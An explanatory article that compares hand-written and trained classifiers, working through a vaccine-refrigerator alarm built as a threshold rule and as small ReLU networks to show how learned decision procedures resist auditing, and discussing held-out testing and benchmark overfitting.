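# Rule-based and data-driven classifiers: a worked comparison, and why learned decision procedures are harder to audit

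## What a classifier is, and the two ways of making one

A classifier is a procedure that takes the description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". A refrigerator alarm that sounds above 8 °C is also a classifier. There are two ways to make a classifier. A person can write down the condition that separates the classes, or a training procedure can adjust the numbers in a formula until its answers fit a collection of examples whose classes someone has already recorded. Either way can produce a classifier that is right most of the time, but the two differ in how far other people can check the result and in what happens when someone tries to change it.

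### Writing the condition, or fitting it to examples

The first spam filters used written rules that picked out particular features of spam, and the next generation compared the whole of each incoming message with earlier spam, according to the programmer Paul Graham (2002). Graham himself spent about six months writing software that looked for individual features before he switched to a statistical filter, as he describes in an essay that Luka (2003) reposted to a mailing list. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages wrongly flagged). By his own count, the statistical filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham treated a message as spam when its computed probability of being spam was above 0.9, but he said the exact threshold hardly mattered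 because few messages scored in the middle of the range.

That 0.9 is a parameter, meaning a number inside a classifier that affects its output. It is hand-specified, which means a person chose it for a reason he could state and did not fit it to data. The same filter also has parameters fitted to data, because the probabilities it attached to individual words came from his old mail.

A written classifier can be much longer than one line. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing measurements at a medical centre in San Francisco. Its medical knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules. One rule treated four conditions, when all were met, as strongly suggestive evidence of emphysema. Two of the four were at least mild airway obstruction and a total lung capacity of at least 110% of the predicted value. The rules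 were not in any textbook, so engineers elicited them from a lung specialist using 100 cases chosen to span the range of disease. Gaps and contradictions in the rules sometimes surprised the specialist, and the engineers kept adding rules until most of the problems were gone.

In the second way of making a classifier, people supply labelled examples instead of writing the condition. A label is the class recorded as correct for an example. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate this with a spam filter. People mark a collection of emails as spam or not spam, training extracts patterns from the marked emails, and the filter applies those patterns to new ones.

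Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* describes a simple early example of the procedure, demonstrated by Frank Rosenblatt. A scanner of 20 by 20 photocells read white cards, each with a black dot somewhere on it, as 400 black or white pixels. The computer held a weight for each pixel. Operators fed in cards one at a time, each with the correct answer, "left" or "right", and the weights changed as they did so. The aim was to find weights that gave the correct side without anyone writing down which pixels count as left.

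Rosenblatt's machine was a very simple neural network. A neural network is a formula built of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The last layer's output gives the class. Training sets the weights by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the error on the labelled examples. Any classifier whose numbers come from training on labelled examples is a learned classifier, whether or not it is a network.

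The examples that set the parameters form the training set. A classifier can do well on those examples by fitting patterns that appear in them by chance, so developers keep other labelled examples back as a test set, also called held-out data. They use the test set only to estimate accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers usually split one pool of examples at random. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, also distinguishes training data from test data, and adds validation data, which developers use to tune the learning process.

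The same test works for written classifiers. Feigenbaum's group ran PUFF on 150 cases that had not been used to write its rules. Its diagnoses agreed with an expert's in roughly 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the disease and on how close a match in severity counted as agreement. The labels were an expert's readings, so the figure measures agreement with an expert, who may have been wrong about some of the patients.

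### Who chose the numbers, and what form the procedure has

Classifiers differ in origin (whether a person chose the numbers or they were derived from data) and in form (whether the procedure is short enough to read or is large). Every combination exists, but people often treat "rules" versus "machine learning" as a single contrast.

| | Short and readable | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **A person chose the numbers** | An alarm that sounds above 8 °C | XCON, a base of 6,200 written rules |
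| **Data set the numbers** | A three-rule list that predicts reoffending | A trained neural network |

The alarm is a threshold rule, which compares one measured quantity with one fixed number. Anyone can read the rule, and whoever chose 8 as the threshold can explain why.

The rule list for predicting reoffending in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) is almost as easy to read. A reader checks three conditions in order and stops at the first that holds: the person is male and aged 18 to 20, the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or the person has more than three prior offences. If any condition holds, the prediction is "yes", meaning the person will reoffend within two years. Otherwise it is "no". A man of 19 with no prior offences gets "yes", and a man of 30 with three prior offences gets "no".

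But a search program called CORELS, rather than a person, put the line after the third offence. CORELS builds lists rule by rule. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest score, meaning error plus a penalty for length, that any completion could reach on the training data. If a finished list already has a lower score, the program discards the unfinished list and all its completions. When nothing remains to examine, the program has proved that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower score on the training data. This is a strong guarantee of fit, but it gives no reason for any of the numbers. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are only for prediction. They are not causal models, and they don't account for the benefit of a correct "yes" or the harm of a mistaken one.

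XCON is the opposite case. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used it to configure the systems its customers ordered. People wrote its rules, about 750 of them in the version delivered in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. Strictly, XCON was not a classifier, because it took in an order and produced a set of diagrams (McDermott, 1980, in *R1*, the program's earlier name). It still illustrates the point about form, because a person can read any one of its rules without being able to say what all 6,200 will do together.

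A sizable trained network is hard to read and has no author who could explain it. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) repeats the common view that ordinary multilayer networks are not interpretable, because the boundaries they draw between classes are complex and how they reach a decision is obscure. Lipton, however, argues that no type of classifier is inherently readable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact network.

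A classifier's form can also change while its origin stays the same. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents an algorithm that converts a trained network into a list of rules. People can read the rules if there are few enough of them, but the rules are no more the product of reasoning than the weights they came from. A network also need not be learned. *Learning Spam* describes SpamAssassin, a mail filter that fed a large set of handmade features into a simple perceptron, a network of the kind Rosenblatt built, whose weights people had tuned by hand.

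European law has had trouble with the distinction between origin and form. *Recital 12* of the AI Act excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons", which is a test of origin. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, although their rules came from human experts. They leave out database filters that follow fixed instructions, but also some predictors that use data, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's comment on an earlier draft, found no obvious logic in the examples and judged that the recital's contradictions about human-written rules had been "replicated and magnified". An auditor does better to consider origin and form separately, because a number's origin determines whether anyone can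 give a reason for it, and the classifier's form determines whether anyone can follow what the numbers do.

### Expert systems and perceptrons

Programs built on large sets of written rules became known as expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define them as programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems. The hard part was getting that knowledge from the experts. Feigenbaum thought much of it was private to the expert, who "knows more than he is aware of knowing", so a second person had to uncover it case by case. The expert system PUFF took less than 50 hours of a specialist's time, but its field was narrow and its engineers reused parts of an older program. *Learning Linear Causal Models* calls such difficulties the "knowledge bottleneck" and adds that for many tasks there is no expert to interview.

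Training a classifier on examples removes the need to interview experts for rules. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed a network as a model of how a brain might store information. Its units fire when their combined input reaches a threshold, and reinforcement strengthens the units that were active. He argued that such a system could classify new stimuli at better than chance if the members of each class resembled one another. Smithsonian Magazine describes footage from the mid-1960s in which a researcher trains a perceptron on slides of faces, using one switch marked "man / woman" and another marked "wrong / right". Later networks have more layers and far more parameters. They can extract useful features that people once had to specify from raw data, but they typically need a great many examples to do it.

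### Audit, control and four questions

An audit is a check, open to others, of whether a decision procedure does what it should. Control is the ability to set, limit, change or stop what a classifier does. An owner who cannot tell how a classifier reaches its decisions can still switch it off, but will struggle to repair it. How much an auditor can learn depends largely on what they may look at. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them see the parameters and the internal values computed for each input.

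An auditor can put four questions to the makers of any classifier:

1. How often is it right?
2. Why did it decide this case so?
3. Is there any case in which it does something forbidden?
4. What else changes if we change it?

Estimating a classifier's performance requires only black-box access and a set of labelled cases. As Lipton observes, the common measures of performance need only predictions and correct answers, so the method is the same however the classifier was made and whatever form it takes. The estimate holds for cases like the ones in the test. It can be wrong under distribution shift, when the cases a classifier is used on differ from those it was trained and tested on.

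An auditor who asks why a case came out as it did may want to know which steps led from the input to the output. Lipton's strictest sense of transparency requires that a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time. He adds that a decision tree can be very large even though the path any one case takes through it is short. A large system of written rules may also have a short explanation for a single case. MYCIN, the older program behind PUFF, could explain its line of reasoning. Anyone with white-box access can see a network's steps too, but they are multiplications and sums, and few of them correspond to anything with a name. The auditor may also want to know why a step is there. An auditor could have asked a specialist about PUFF's 110%, but the only available explanation for the line after the third offence is that it suited the training data.

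The third question covers every possible case, including those that no test contained. With three rules, a person can answer it by reading them. Suppose the law forbade predicting that a woman with no prior offences will reoffend. The first rule applies only to men and the other two require at least two prior offences, so the list never makes that prediction. Nobody can check this by eye for 6,200 rules or a large network.

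Changes are just as easy to trace in a short list. If someone raises its last condition from more than three prior offences to more than five, people with four or five switch to "no", except men of 18 to 20, whom the first rule still catches, and no one else's result changes. XCON's rules could also be edited, but Soloway and colleagues report that the system was becoming steadily harder to change. Rosenblatt pointed out that any one association in a perceptron may draw on a large proportion of the units, so removing some of them hardly affects any single response and instead causes a general decline in all responses. This makes a network resistant to damage, but it also means that an engineer who wants to correct one decision without changing the rest has no obvious place to start.

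## The same alarm as a written rule and as a trained network

A refrigerator alarm is simple enough to build both as a written rule and as a network, and to follow every calculation. This example is invented, and the networks below were not trained. Their weights are short decimals to keep the arithmetic manageable. The refrigerator holds vaccine and reports a single temperature, x, in °C. Each labelled example pairs one reading with a record of whether the batch was spoiled.

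### The written rule

The written version is a threshold rule that sounds the alarm if x is above 8. This is the top of the recommended range for storing vaccines, which *Visual inspection of vaccine storage conditions in general practices* gives as 2 to 8 °C. The paper also explains that heat damage accumulates. Pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine is stable for two weeks at 20 to 25 °C and for one week at 37 °C, but loses 10% or more of its potency per day above 45 °C.

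Whoever wrote the rule forgot about freezing. Many vaccines contain aluminium compounds that clump irreversibly when frozen, which weakens the vaccine. The hepatitis B vaccine, the most sensitive of them, freezes at -0.5 °C. If the refrigerator drops to -5 °C, the batch is ruined but the alarm doesn't sound.

People do overlook cold in practice. *Reducing the loss of vaccines from accidental freezing in the cold chain*, a study from Tunisia, calls heat "the better-known hazard". In an earlier monitoring exercise there, 6 of 10 refrigerators regularly fell below 0 °C, although staff had been reading the thermometers twice a day, as recommended. Vials have carried heat indicators for decades but still have none for freezing, according to *Using freeze-preventive cold boxes in rural Nepal*. In *Vaccine cold chain in general practices*, 15% of 75 refrigerators reached 0 °C. *Vaccine Cold Chain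 Performance Across Seven Provinces and Two Seasons in Nepal* reports a low of -12.1 °C in a walk-in cold room, where the constructed rule would have raised no alarm.

Anyone who knows that freezing ruins vaccines can find this fault by reading the rule, without any data or access to the refrigerator. The rule only compares the temperature with an upper limit, so the alarm never goes off when the refrigerator is too cold.

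Real alarms have a second limit and also measure time. TechNet-21, a website for people who run immunisation programmes, describes a recorder that raises an alarm after 60 consecutive minutes at -0.5 °C or lower, or after 10 consecutive hours at 8 °C or higher. The Logistics Cluster, a humanitarian logistics network, gives the same limits and durations. That rule has four parameters and is still short enough to read. The constructed alarm leaves out duration, so it labels a batch as spoiled or not from a single reading, even though one reading can't settle the question.

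### Network A, computed forwards

Suppose that a second developer has a collection of labelled readings, including some from frozen batches, and trains a small network on them. The developer writes no condition about heat or cold. Training produces network A:

- h1 = max(0, 0.9x - 5.4)
- h2 = max(0, -1.2x + 2.4)
- z = 1.1·h1 + 0.8·h2 - 1.98
- alarm if z is above 0

The network has seven parameters, two in each of the first two lines and three in the third. h1 and h2 are called hidden units because they sit between the input and the output. Each computes a straight-line function of the temperature and replaces any negative result with 0. This replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. *Shallow Neural Network*, a set of lecture slides by Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024), calls it the most common choice for the step between layers. A unit is active when its output is above 0 and inactive otherwise.

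At 9 °C, the first unit gives 0.9 × 9 - 5.4 = 2.7. The second gives -1.2 × 9 + 2.4 = -8.4, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The output is then 1.1 × 2.7 + 0.8 × 0 - 1.98 = 0.99, which is above 0, so the alarm sounds. The same calculation at two other temperatures gives:

| Temperature | h1 | h2 | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 °C | 2.7 | 0 | 0.99 | alarm |
| 5 °C | 0 | 0 | -1.98 | no alarm |
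| -5 °C | 0 | 8.4 | 4.74 | alarm |

Network A raises the alarm at -5 °C, where the written rule does not. But someone who had only the formulas would have trouble saying which temperatures set off the alarm, because neither the number 8 nor any freezing point appears among the seven parameters.

### Recovering the network's rule

The first unit is active when 0.9x - 5.4 is above 0, which means x is above 6. The second is active when -1.2x + 2.4 is above 0, which means x is below 2. These two temperatures divide the scale into three ranges, and within each range the network's output is a straight-line function of x.

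| Piece | Active unit | z | Alarm when |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 2 | h2 | -0.96x - 0.06 | x is below -0.0625 |
| x from 2 to 6 | none | -1.98 | never |
| x above 6 | h1 | 0.99x - 7.92 | x is above 8 |

In the top piece, for example, z = 1.1(0.9x - 5.4) - 1.98 = 0.99x - 7.92, which crosses 0 at x = 8. Network A is therefore equivalent to one rule: alarm above 8.0 °C or below -0.0625 °C.

The method works because a ReLU network computes a continuous function made of straight pieces. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that ReLU networks with a single output can represent every function of this kind, and no others. With one input and one layer of hidden units, each unit adds at most one bend, which Münchmeyer and Shiu call a "joint" in their slides. Two hidden units therefore give at most three pieces, and three give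 at most four.

The recovered rule shows that network A learned about freezing from the spoiled batches at low temperatures, although nobody stated a rule for it. On this point the trained network is the better alarm, and the algebra lets a person confirm this.

The algebra does not explain why the network's cold limit is where it is. The developer could defend the written rule's limit of -0.5 °C by pointing to the hepatitis B vaccine, but the only defence of the network's -0.0625 °C is that it suited the training set, as with the learned rule list for reoffending. Here the difference is harmless because the network's alarm just sounds a little early.

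The individual parameters do not correspond to the limits either. The hot limit is (5.4 + 1.98/1.1)/0.9, so it depends on four of the seven parameters. The cold limit also depends on four, and both limits depend on -1.98. Different parameters can even give the same rule. Doubling 0.9 and -5.4 and halving 1.1 leaves the network's output unchanged at every temperature. An auditor who compared two such networks number by number could wrongly conclude that they were different alarms.

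### One training step

To make each of its small corrections, the training procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an example. It first converts z into a probability of spoilage:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

This is the sigmoid function. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses it the same way, with "yes" as the answer when the probability is above 0.5. Since p is exactly 0.5 when z is 0, that is the same test as "alarm if z is above 0". At 9 °C, where z is 0.99, p is 0.729.

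The logistic loss then scores the prediction. The loss is -ln(p) if the batch was spoiled and -ln(1 - p) if it was not, so a confident wrong answer produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

The procedure uses the slope of the loss with respect to z. The label y is 1 for spoiled and 0 for not spoiled. When y = 1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(-z)), and its slope is -e^(-z)/(1 + e^(-z)), which simplifies to p - 1. When y = 0, the loss is ln(1 + e^z), and its slope is p. In both cases the slope equals the error, p - y, which is the predicted probability minus the label.

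One training example is a reading of 9 °C with the label "spoiled". The error is 0.729 - 1 = -0.271. The procedure multiplies this error by each parameter's effect on z to get that parameter's gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter. It then multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, which sets the size of the step and is 0.01 here, and subtracts the result from the parameter.

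| Parameter | Effect on z | Gradient | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | h1 = 2.7 | -0.731 | 1.1073 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 × 9 = 9.9 | -2.682 | 0.9268 |
| -5.4 | 1.1 | -0.298 | -5.3970 |
| -1.98 | 1 | -0.271 | -1.9773 |
| -1.2, 2.4 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | no change |

The three parameters in the last row belong to the second unit. It is inactive at 9 °C, so small changes to them do not affect z.

The step raises the predicted probability of spoilage at 9 °C from 0.729 to 0.783, as it should for this example. Network A had already classified the reading correctly, but the logistic loss falls whenever the probability moves closer to the label, so training still adjusts the weights to raise it.

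The step also changes the alarm at other temperatures. Solving the pieces again with the new values gives a hot limit of 7.75 °C instead of 8.00 °C, so a refrigerator at 7.8 °C, inside the recommended range, now sets off the alarm. The cold limit also moves, from -0.0625 °C to -0.0597 °C, even though the example was a warm one. Both limits depend on the parameter -1.98, so any step that changes it moves both unless another change cancels the effect.

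Other examples can move the limits in the opposite direction. Suppose the next reading is 7.8 °C with the label "not spoiled". The network now gives it a probability of 0.513, so the error is positive, and the step raises the hot limit to 8.17 °C and lowers the cold limit to -0.0650 °C. Where the limits settle after many steps depends on the balance among all the examples, so no single reading accounts for either limit.

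### A unit that no training example reaches

Network B is network A with a third hidden unit:

- h3 = max(0, x - 30)
- z = 1.1·h1 + 0.8·h2 - 3·h3 - 1.98

The new unit is inactive up to 30 °C, so the two networks give identical outputs up to that temperature. Above 30 °C, the line becomes z = 0.99x - 7.92 - 3(x - 30) = -2.01x + 82.08. It slopes downwards and crosses 0 at about 40.8 °C. Network B stops sounding the alarm above that temperature.

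At 45 °C, z is -8.37, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of spoilage of about 0.0002. The network therefore classifies the vaccine as fine with near certainty, although pertussis vaccine loses a tenth of its potency every day above this temperature. The probability gets even closer to zero as the temperature rises, because the last piece of the line keeps sloping downwards. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes this pattern in ReLU networks more generally.

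Training could leave such a unit in place. Suppose no reading in the training set exceeds 30 °C, which is plausible for a refrigerator in an ordinary building. Write the unit as h3 = max(0, w·x + b), with output weight v. The starting values are w = 1, b = -30 and v = -3. When the unit is active, the gradients are:

- for v: (p - y) · h3
- for w: (p - y) · v · x
- for b: (p - y) · v

When the unit is inactive, h3 is 0, so the first gradient is 0. The other two are also 0, because the ReLU is flat below its joint and a small change to w or b doesn't change the output. Course slides from the University of Washington state the general rule that the error passed back to a unit always includes the slope of the unit's own function as a factor. If that slope is 0 on every training example, all three gradients are 0 at every step, and the unit keeps its random starting values.

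Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, point out the same danger, that training will not adjust a unit that never activates. They also tested a "leaky" unit, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with 0 and so always has some gradient. In speech recognition networks trained on 300 hours of telephone conversation, the two kinds of unit had word error rates within about 0.1 percentage points of each other on the full test set. They concluded that the zero gradients did not seem to hamper training. This is reassuring about accuracy on ordinary speech, but they did not test inputs far outside the training data. In network B, a leak would let training adjust the third unit's numbers, but only to fit the readings below 30 °C, which contain no information about what should happen at 45 °C.

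Better training would not help either. Arora and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best possible fit for a network of this shape, with one input and one hidden layer. But networks A and B have the same loss on any training set that stops at 30 °C, so an algorithm that uses only that loss has no basis for choosing the one that works in a heatwave. A test on readings from the same range would not distinguish them.

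Network B has large starting values to make the fault visible. If the unit had started with w = 0.1, b = -3 and v = -0.3, its joint would still be at 30 °C, but it would lower the slope of the line by only 0.03, and the alarm would sound at every temperature above 8 °C. An untouched unit does serious harm only if its starting weights are large enough to outweigh what the rest of the network has learned.

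Training on one hot example would change the unit, but the correction could introduce another error. Suppose training continues with a reading of 45 °C, labelled "spoiled", at the same learning rate of 0.01. A single step changes w from 1 to about -0.35, which makes the third unit inactive at any temperature a refrigerator could reach. The alarm now sounds at 45 °C. But the same step lowers the hot limit to about 4.8 °C, so the alarm also sounds at 5 °C, in the middle of the recommended range. Later examples would have to correct the limit. A smaller learning rate would have made the change smaller.

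### When weight decay moves the untouched numbers

A parameter that receives no gradient can still change if the training procedure uses weight decay, as many do. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards 0 at each step, usually by multiplying it by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and a decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.1, the parameter is multiplied by 0.999 at each step.

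Suppose that the rest of network B stays fixed while the third unit decays. The unit's joint stays at 30 °C because w and b shrink in proportion. Its effect on the slope is v × w, which fades faster than v or w alone because both are shrinking. After about 105 steps, when v and w are each at 90% of their starting values, the network gives no alarm above 45.1 °C, instead of above 40.8 °C. After about 555 steps, the unit is too weak to turn the line downwards, and the fault disappears without anyone correcting it or any training example showing that 45 °C is dangerous.

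The same thing happens in large language models, which store a row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). In many models, training adjusts a token's input row only when that token appears in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that an unseen token's input row drifts towards 0 if the developers apply weight decay to it and otherwise stays at its initial value. They searched a range of models for such tokens and typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. If one of these tokens appears in a user's input, the model may produce garbled text.

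Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested this explanation on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model whose training data are public. It had 251 input rows that were almost exactly 0, and none of the corresponding tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The sample was a small part of the training data, so a few of the tokens may have appeared elsewhere. However, 250 of the rows had shrunk to nearly the same length, about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is roughly what weight decay alone would produce over the training run. That uniform length is hard to explain in any other way.

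Liu and colleagues show that in some newer types of language model, a row of numbers close to 0 can make the gradients so large that they overflow the computer's number format. Common training software then sets every gradient for that batch of examples to 0 and reports no error. When they continued training one model on Telugu text, this cancelled the update on about 20% of steps.

Weight decay can also move numbers that engineers meant to keep fixed. In *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), engineers added tokens for Indian languages to an existing model and set the gradients of its old rows to 0 to protect them. Weight decay still changed the old rows by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The training loss looked normal, but the model's scores in English fell almost to the level of guessing.

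### What an auditor reads off each

An auditor with the written rule can immediately state how the alarm behaves at every temperature and can ask the rule's author why there is no lower limit. For network A, the auditor needs white-box access, two joints and three short equations to get a rule of the same kind. The auditor can then give a good answer to the question about freezing.

Network B takes one more piece, and its recovered rule is to alarm below -0.0625 °C or from just above 8 °C up to about 40.8 °C. In this form, the fault is as obvious as the missing cold limit in the written rule. It is much harder to see in the network's own formulas, where the only hint is a coefficient of -3 on a unit that is inactive in normal use. An auditor with black-box access would have to think to test a temperature above about 40.8 °C, because the two networks give the same answer at every temperature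 below that.

An auditor who only wants to understand one decision has less to do. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) shows that for any single input, a network of this type acts as a linear classifier with an explicit boundary. At 9 °C only the first unit is active, so the formula is 0.99x - 7.92, and the alarm sounds because 9 is above the boundary of 8. That formula applies only as far as the next joint, and at 45 °C network B uses a different one. An auditor could therefore explain the decision at 9 °C correctly and still not know what the network does at 45 °C. To rule out unexpected decisions, the auditor has to check every piece, which takes a few minutes for three hidden units but soon becomes impractical as networks grow.

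## What a held-out test shows and what it misses

An auditor who cannot check every part of a network can still test it on labelled cases, the same way they would test a written rule. But the result depends on which cases are chosen, and a poor choice can produce a high score that the classifier never reaches in use.

### Why the training score is too high

Training can fit chance patterns in the examples, which makes a learned classifier's score on them too high. With the refrigerator alarm, a few batches may spoil even though the thermometer reads a safe 5 °C, perhaps because someone left the vials on a counter the day before. Suppose the training set contains one such batch, at 5.3 °C. Three more hidden units, each adding one bend to the network's output, can create a narrow peak there that sets off the alarm. The network then classifies one more training example correctly, but on new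 readings the peak will mostly cause false alarms.

Large networks can fit almost every example in this way. As a check on their experiments, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained networks on the same data they used to test them. The networks scored 100% on two image tasks and at least 98.9% on three language tasks. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that a network will do well on new cases.

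Developers split off a test set at random, and usually a validation set too. They use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of hidden units or the learning rate. They leave the test set until the end. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) put 70% of their patients in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 20% in the test set. They stopped training after three passes through the training set without an improvement in the validation loss.

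The validation score of the winning version is also too high, because luck helps decide which version wins. Suppose 100 versions of an alarm are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The best of them will typically score about 95% on 200 validation readings, but about 90% on a fresh test set.

The written rule needs no training set, but it still needs a test, because a person can have a good reason for choosing a threshold without knowing how often the refrigerators freeze or how many batches spoil for reasons unrelated to the current temperature.

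### Two alarms, 200 readings

Suppose a tester draws 200 labelled readings at random from a group of clinics, and neither developer has seen the readings. The figures, like the alarms, are invented.

| Readings | Number | Spoiled | Rule correct | Network A correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Between freezing and 8 °C | 148 | 5 | 143 | 143 |
| Above 8 °C | 40 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
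| All | 200 | 54 | 180 | 192 |

The rule is right on 90% of the readings and network A on 96%. Each gives 3 false alarms among the 146 sound batches. The network misses 5 of the 54 spoiled batches and the rule misses 17, which will matter more to whoever pays for the vaccine than the rule's 90% accuracy. Accuracy alone makes the rule look better than it is, because an alarm that never went off would be right on 73% of these readings.

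A different sample of 200 would have given somewhat different scores. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It contains every true accuracy p that is compatible with the observed score s, in the sense that

|s - p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 - p)/n)

where n is the number of test cases. The square root is the standard deviation of the score if the true accuracy is p, and 1.96 standard deviations either way cover about 95% of samples. For the rule, the interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%. For network A it runs from 92.3% to 98.0%.

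The intervals overlap slightly, but both alarms classified the same readings, so we can compare their answers on each one. They agreed on 188 readings, and the network was right on all 12 where they disagreed. If neither alarm were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all 12 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^12, or about 0.0005. This paired sign test clearly favours the network.

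It also assumes that the readings are independent. If the 12 frozen readings all came from one refrigerator on one cold night, they are closer to one observation than to 12, and the test proves very little. In that case, the better argument for the network is that its recovered rule includes a lower limit.

An author who saw these results would probably add a lower limit of -0.5 °C to the written rule. The new rule would also score 192, and the limit is well justified. But because the author used the test set to choose the change, the score would no longer be an unbiased estimate of performance on new data. For this reason, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets, so that each can become a validation set once it has been used.

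### How far off the score can be

The Wilson interval is an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee, provided that the tester draws the cases independently and the classifier was final before anyone looked at them. With n test cases, the chance that the score differs from the true accuracy by t or more is at most

2e^(-2nt²)

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)). With 200 readings, that is √(3.69/400) = 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points either way. The margin is wider than the Wilson interval because the inequality holds for any true accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 10,000 readings would give 1.4 points.

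Suppose that a developer finishes 100 classifiers, tests them all on the same 200 readings and reports the best score. The guarantee has to hold for all 100 at once, so each can have only a hundredth of the 5%. The margin becomes √(ln(100 × 2/0.05)/400) = 0.144, or 14.4 points. Because the number of classifiers is inside a logarithm, the margin grows slowly as more are added. With a million classifiers it would be 20.9 points on 200 readings, but only 3.0 points on 10,000.

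Developers don't usually work like this, though. They try a classifier, look at its score and use it to design the next one. Different scores would have led them to a different classifier, and the guarantee has to cover every classifier they could have ended up with. These soon far outnumber the ones anyone tries. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, therefore advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) offers a way to estimate the damage when people have not done so. It measures how much information it would take to describe the final classifier to an expert who knows the field but nothing that people have learned from the test set. If a short description is enough, the classifier is one of only a few possibilities, and the logarithm of their number stays small.

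### What happened to heavily used test sets

In theory, the problem could be serious, so several groups measured it. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years, often tuning their networks on the test images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images as similar as possible to the old ones. Accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower on the new images.

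In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, taking images from the original sources and having people label them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot account for the ImageNet drop, because the new test set had 10,000 images and a sampling error of at most about 1 point.

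If reusing the old test images had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, since they had benefited from the most tuning, but they tended to lose less than the older ones. On ImageNet the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Two careful attempts to follow the same procedure had produced test sets on which accuracy differed by more than ten points, which is a reason not to take any single accuracy figure too literally.

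Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for the scores competitors see while they work, and a private part, used to choose the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used data from 120 competitions, 34 of which scored entries by accuracy. Public and private scores agreed closely overall in 33 of the 34. Even among the top 10% of entries in the four largest, the scores differed by no more than about 1 point.

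The exceptions are useful to an auditor. In one competition, the split was not properly random. Another had a public test set of only 90 cases. A third had about 4,000 test cases, but they came from seven people, so the effective sample size was far smaller. An alarm test with thousands of readings from seven refrigerators would have the same weakness.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of hyperparameter searches. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) starts from the observation that benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare their systems, often stay useful under heavy reuse for longer than worst-case theory suggests.

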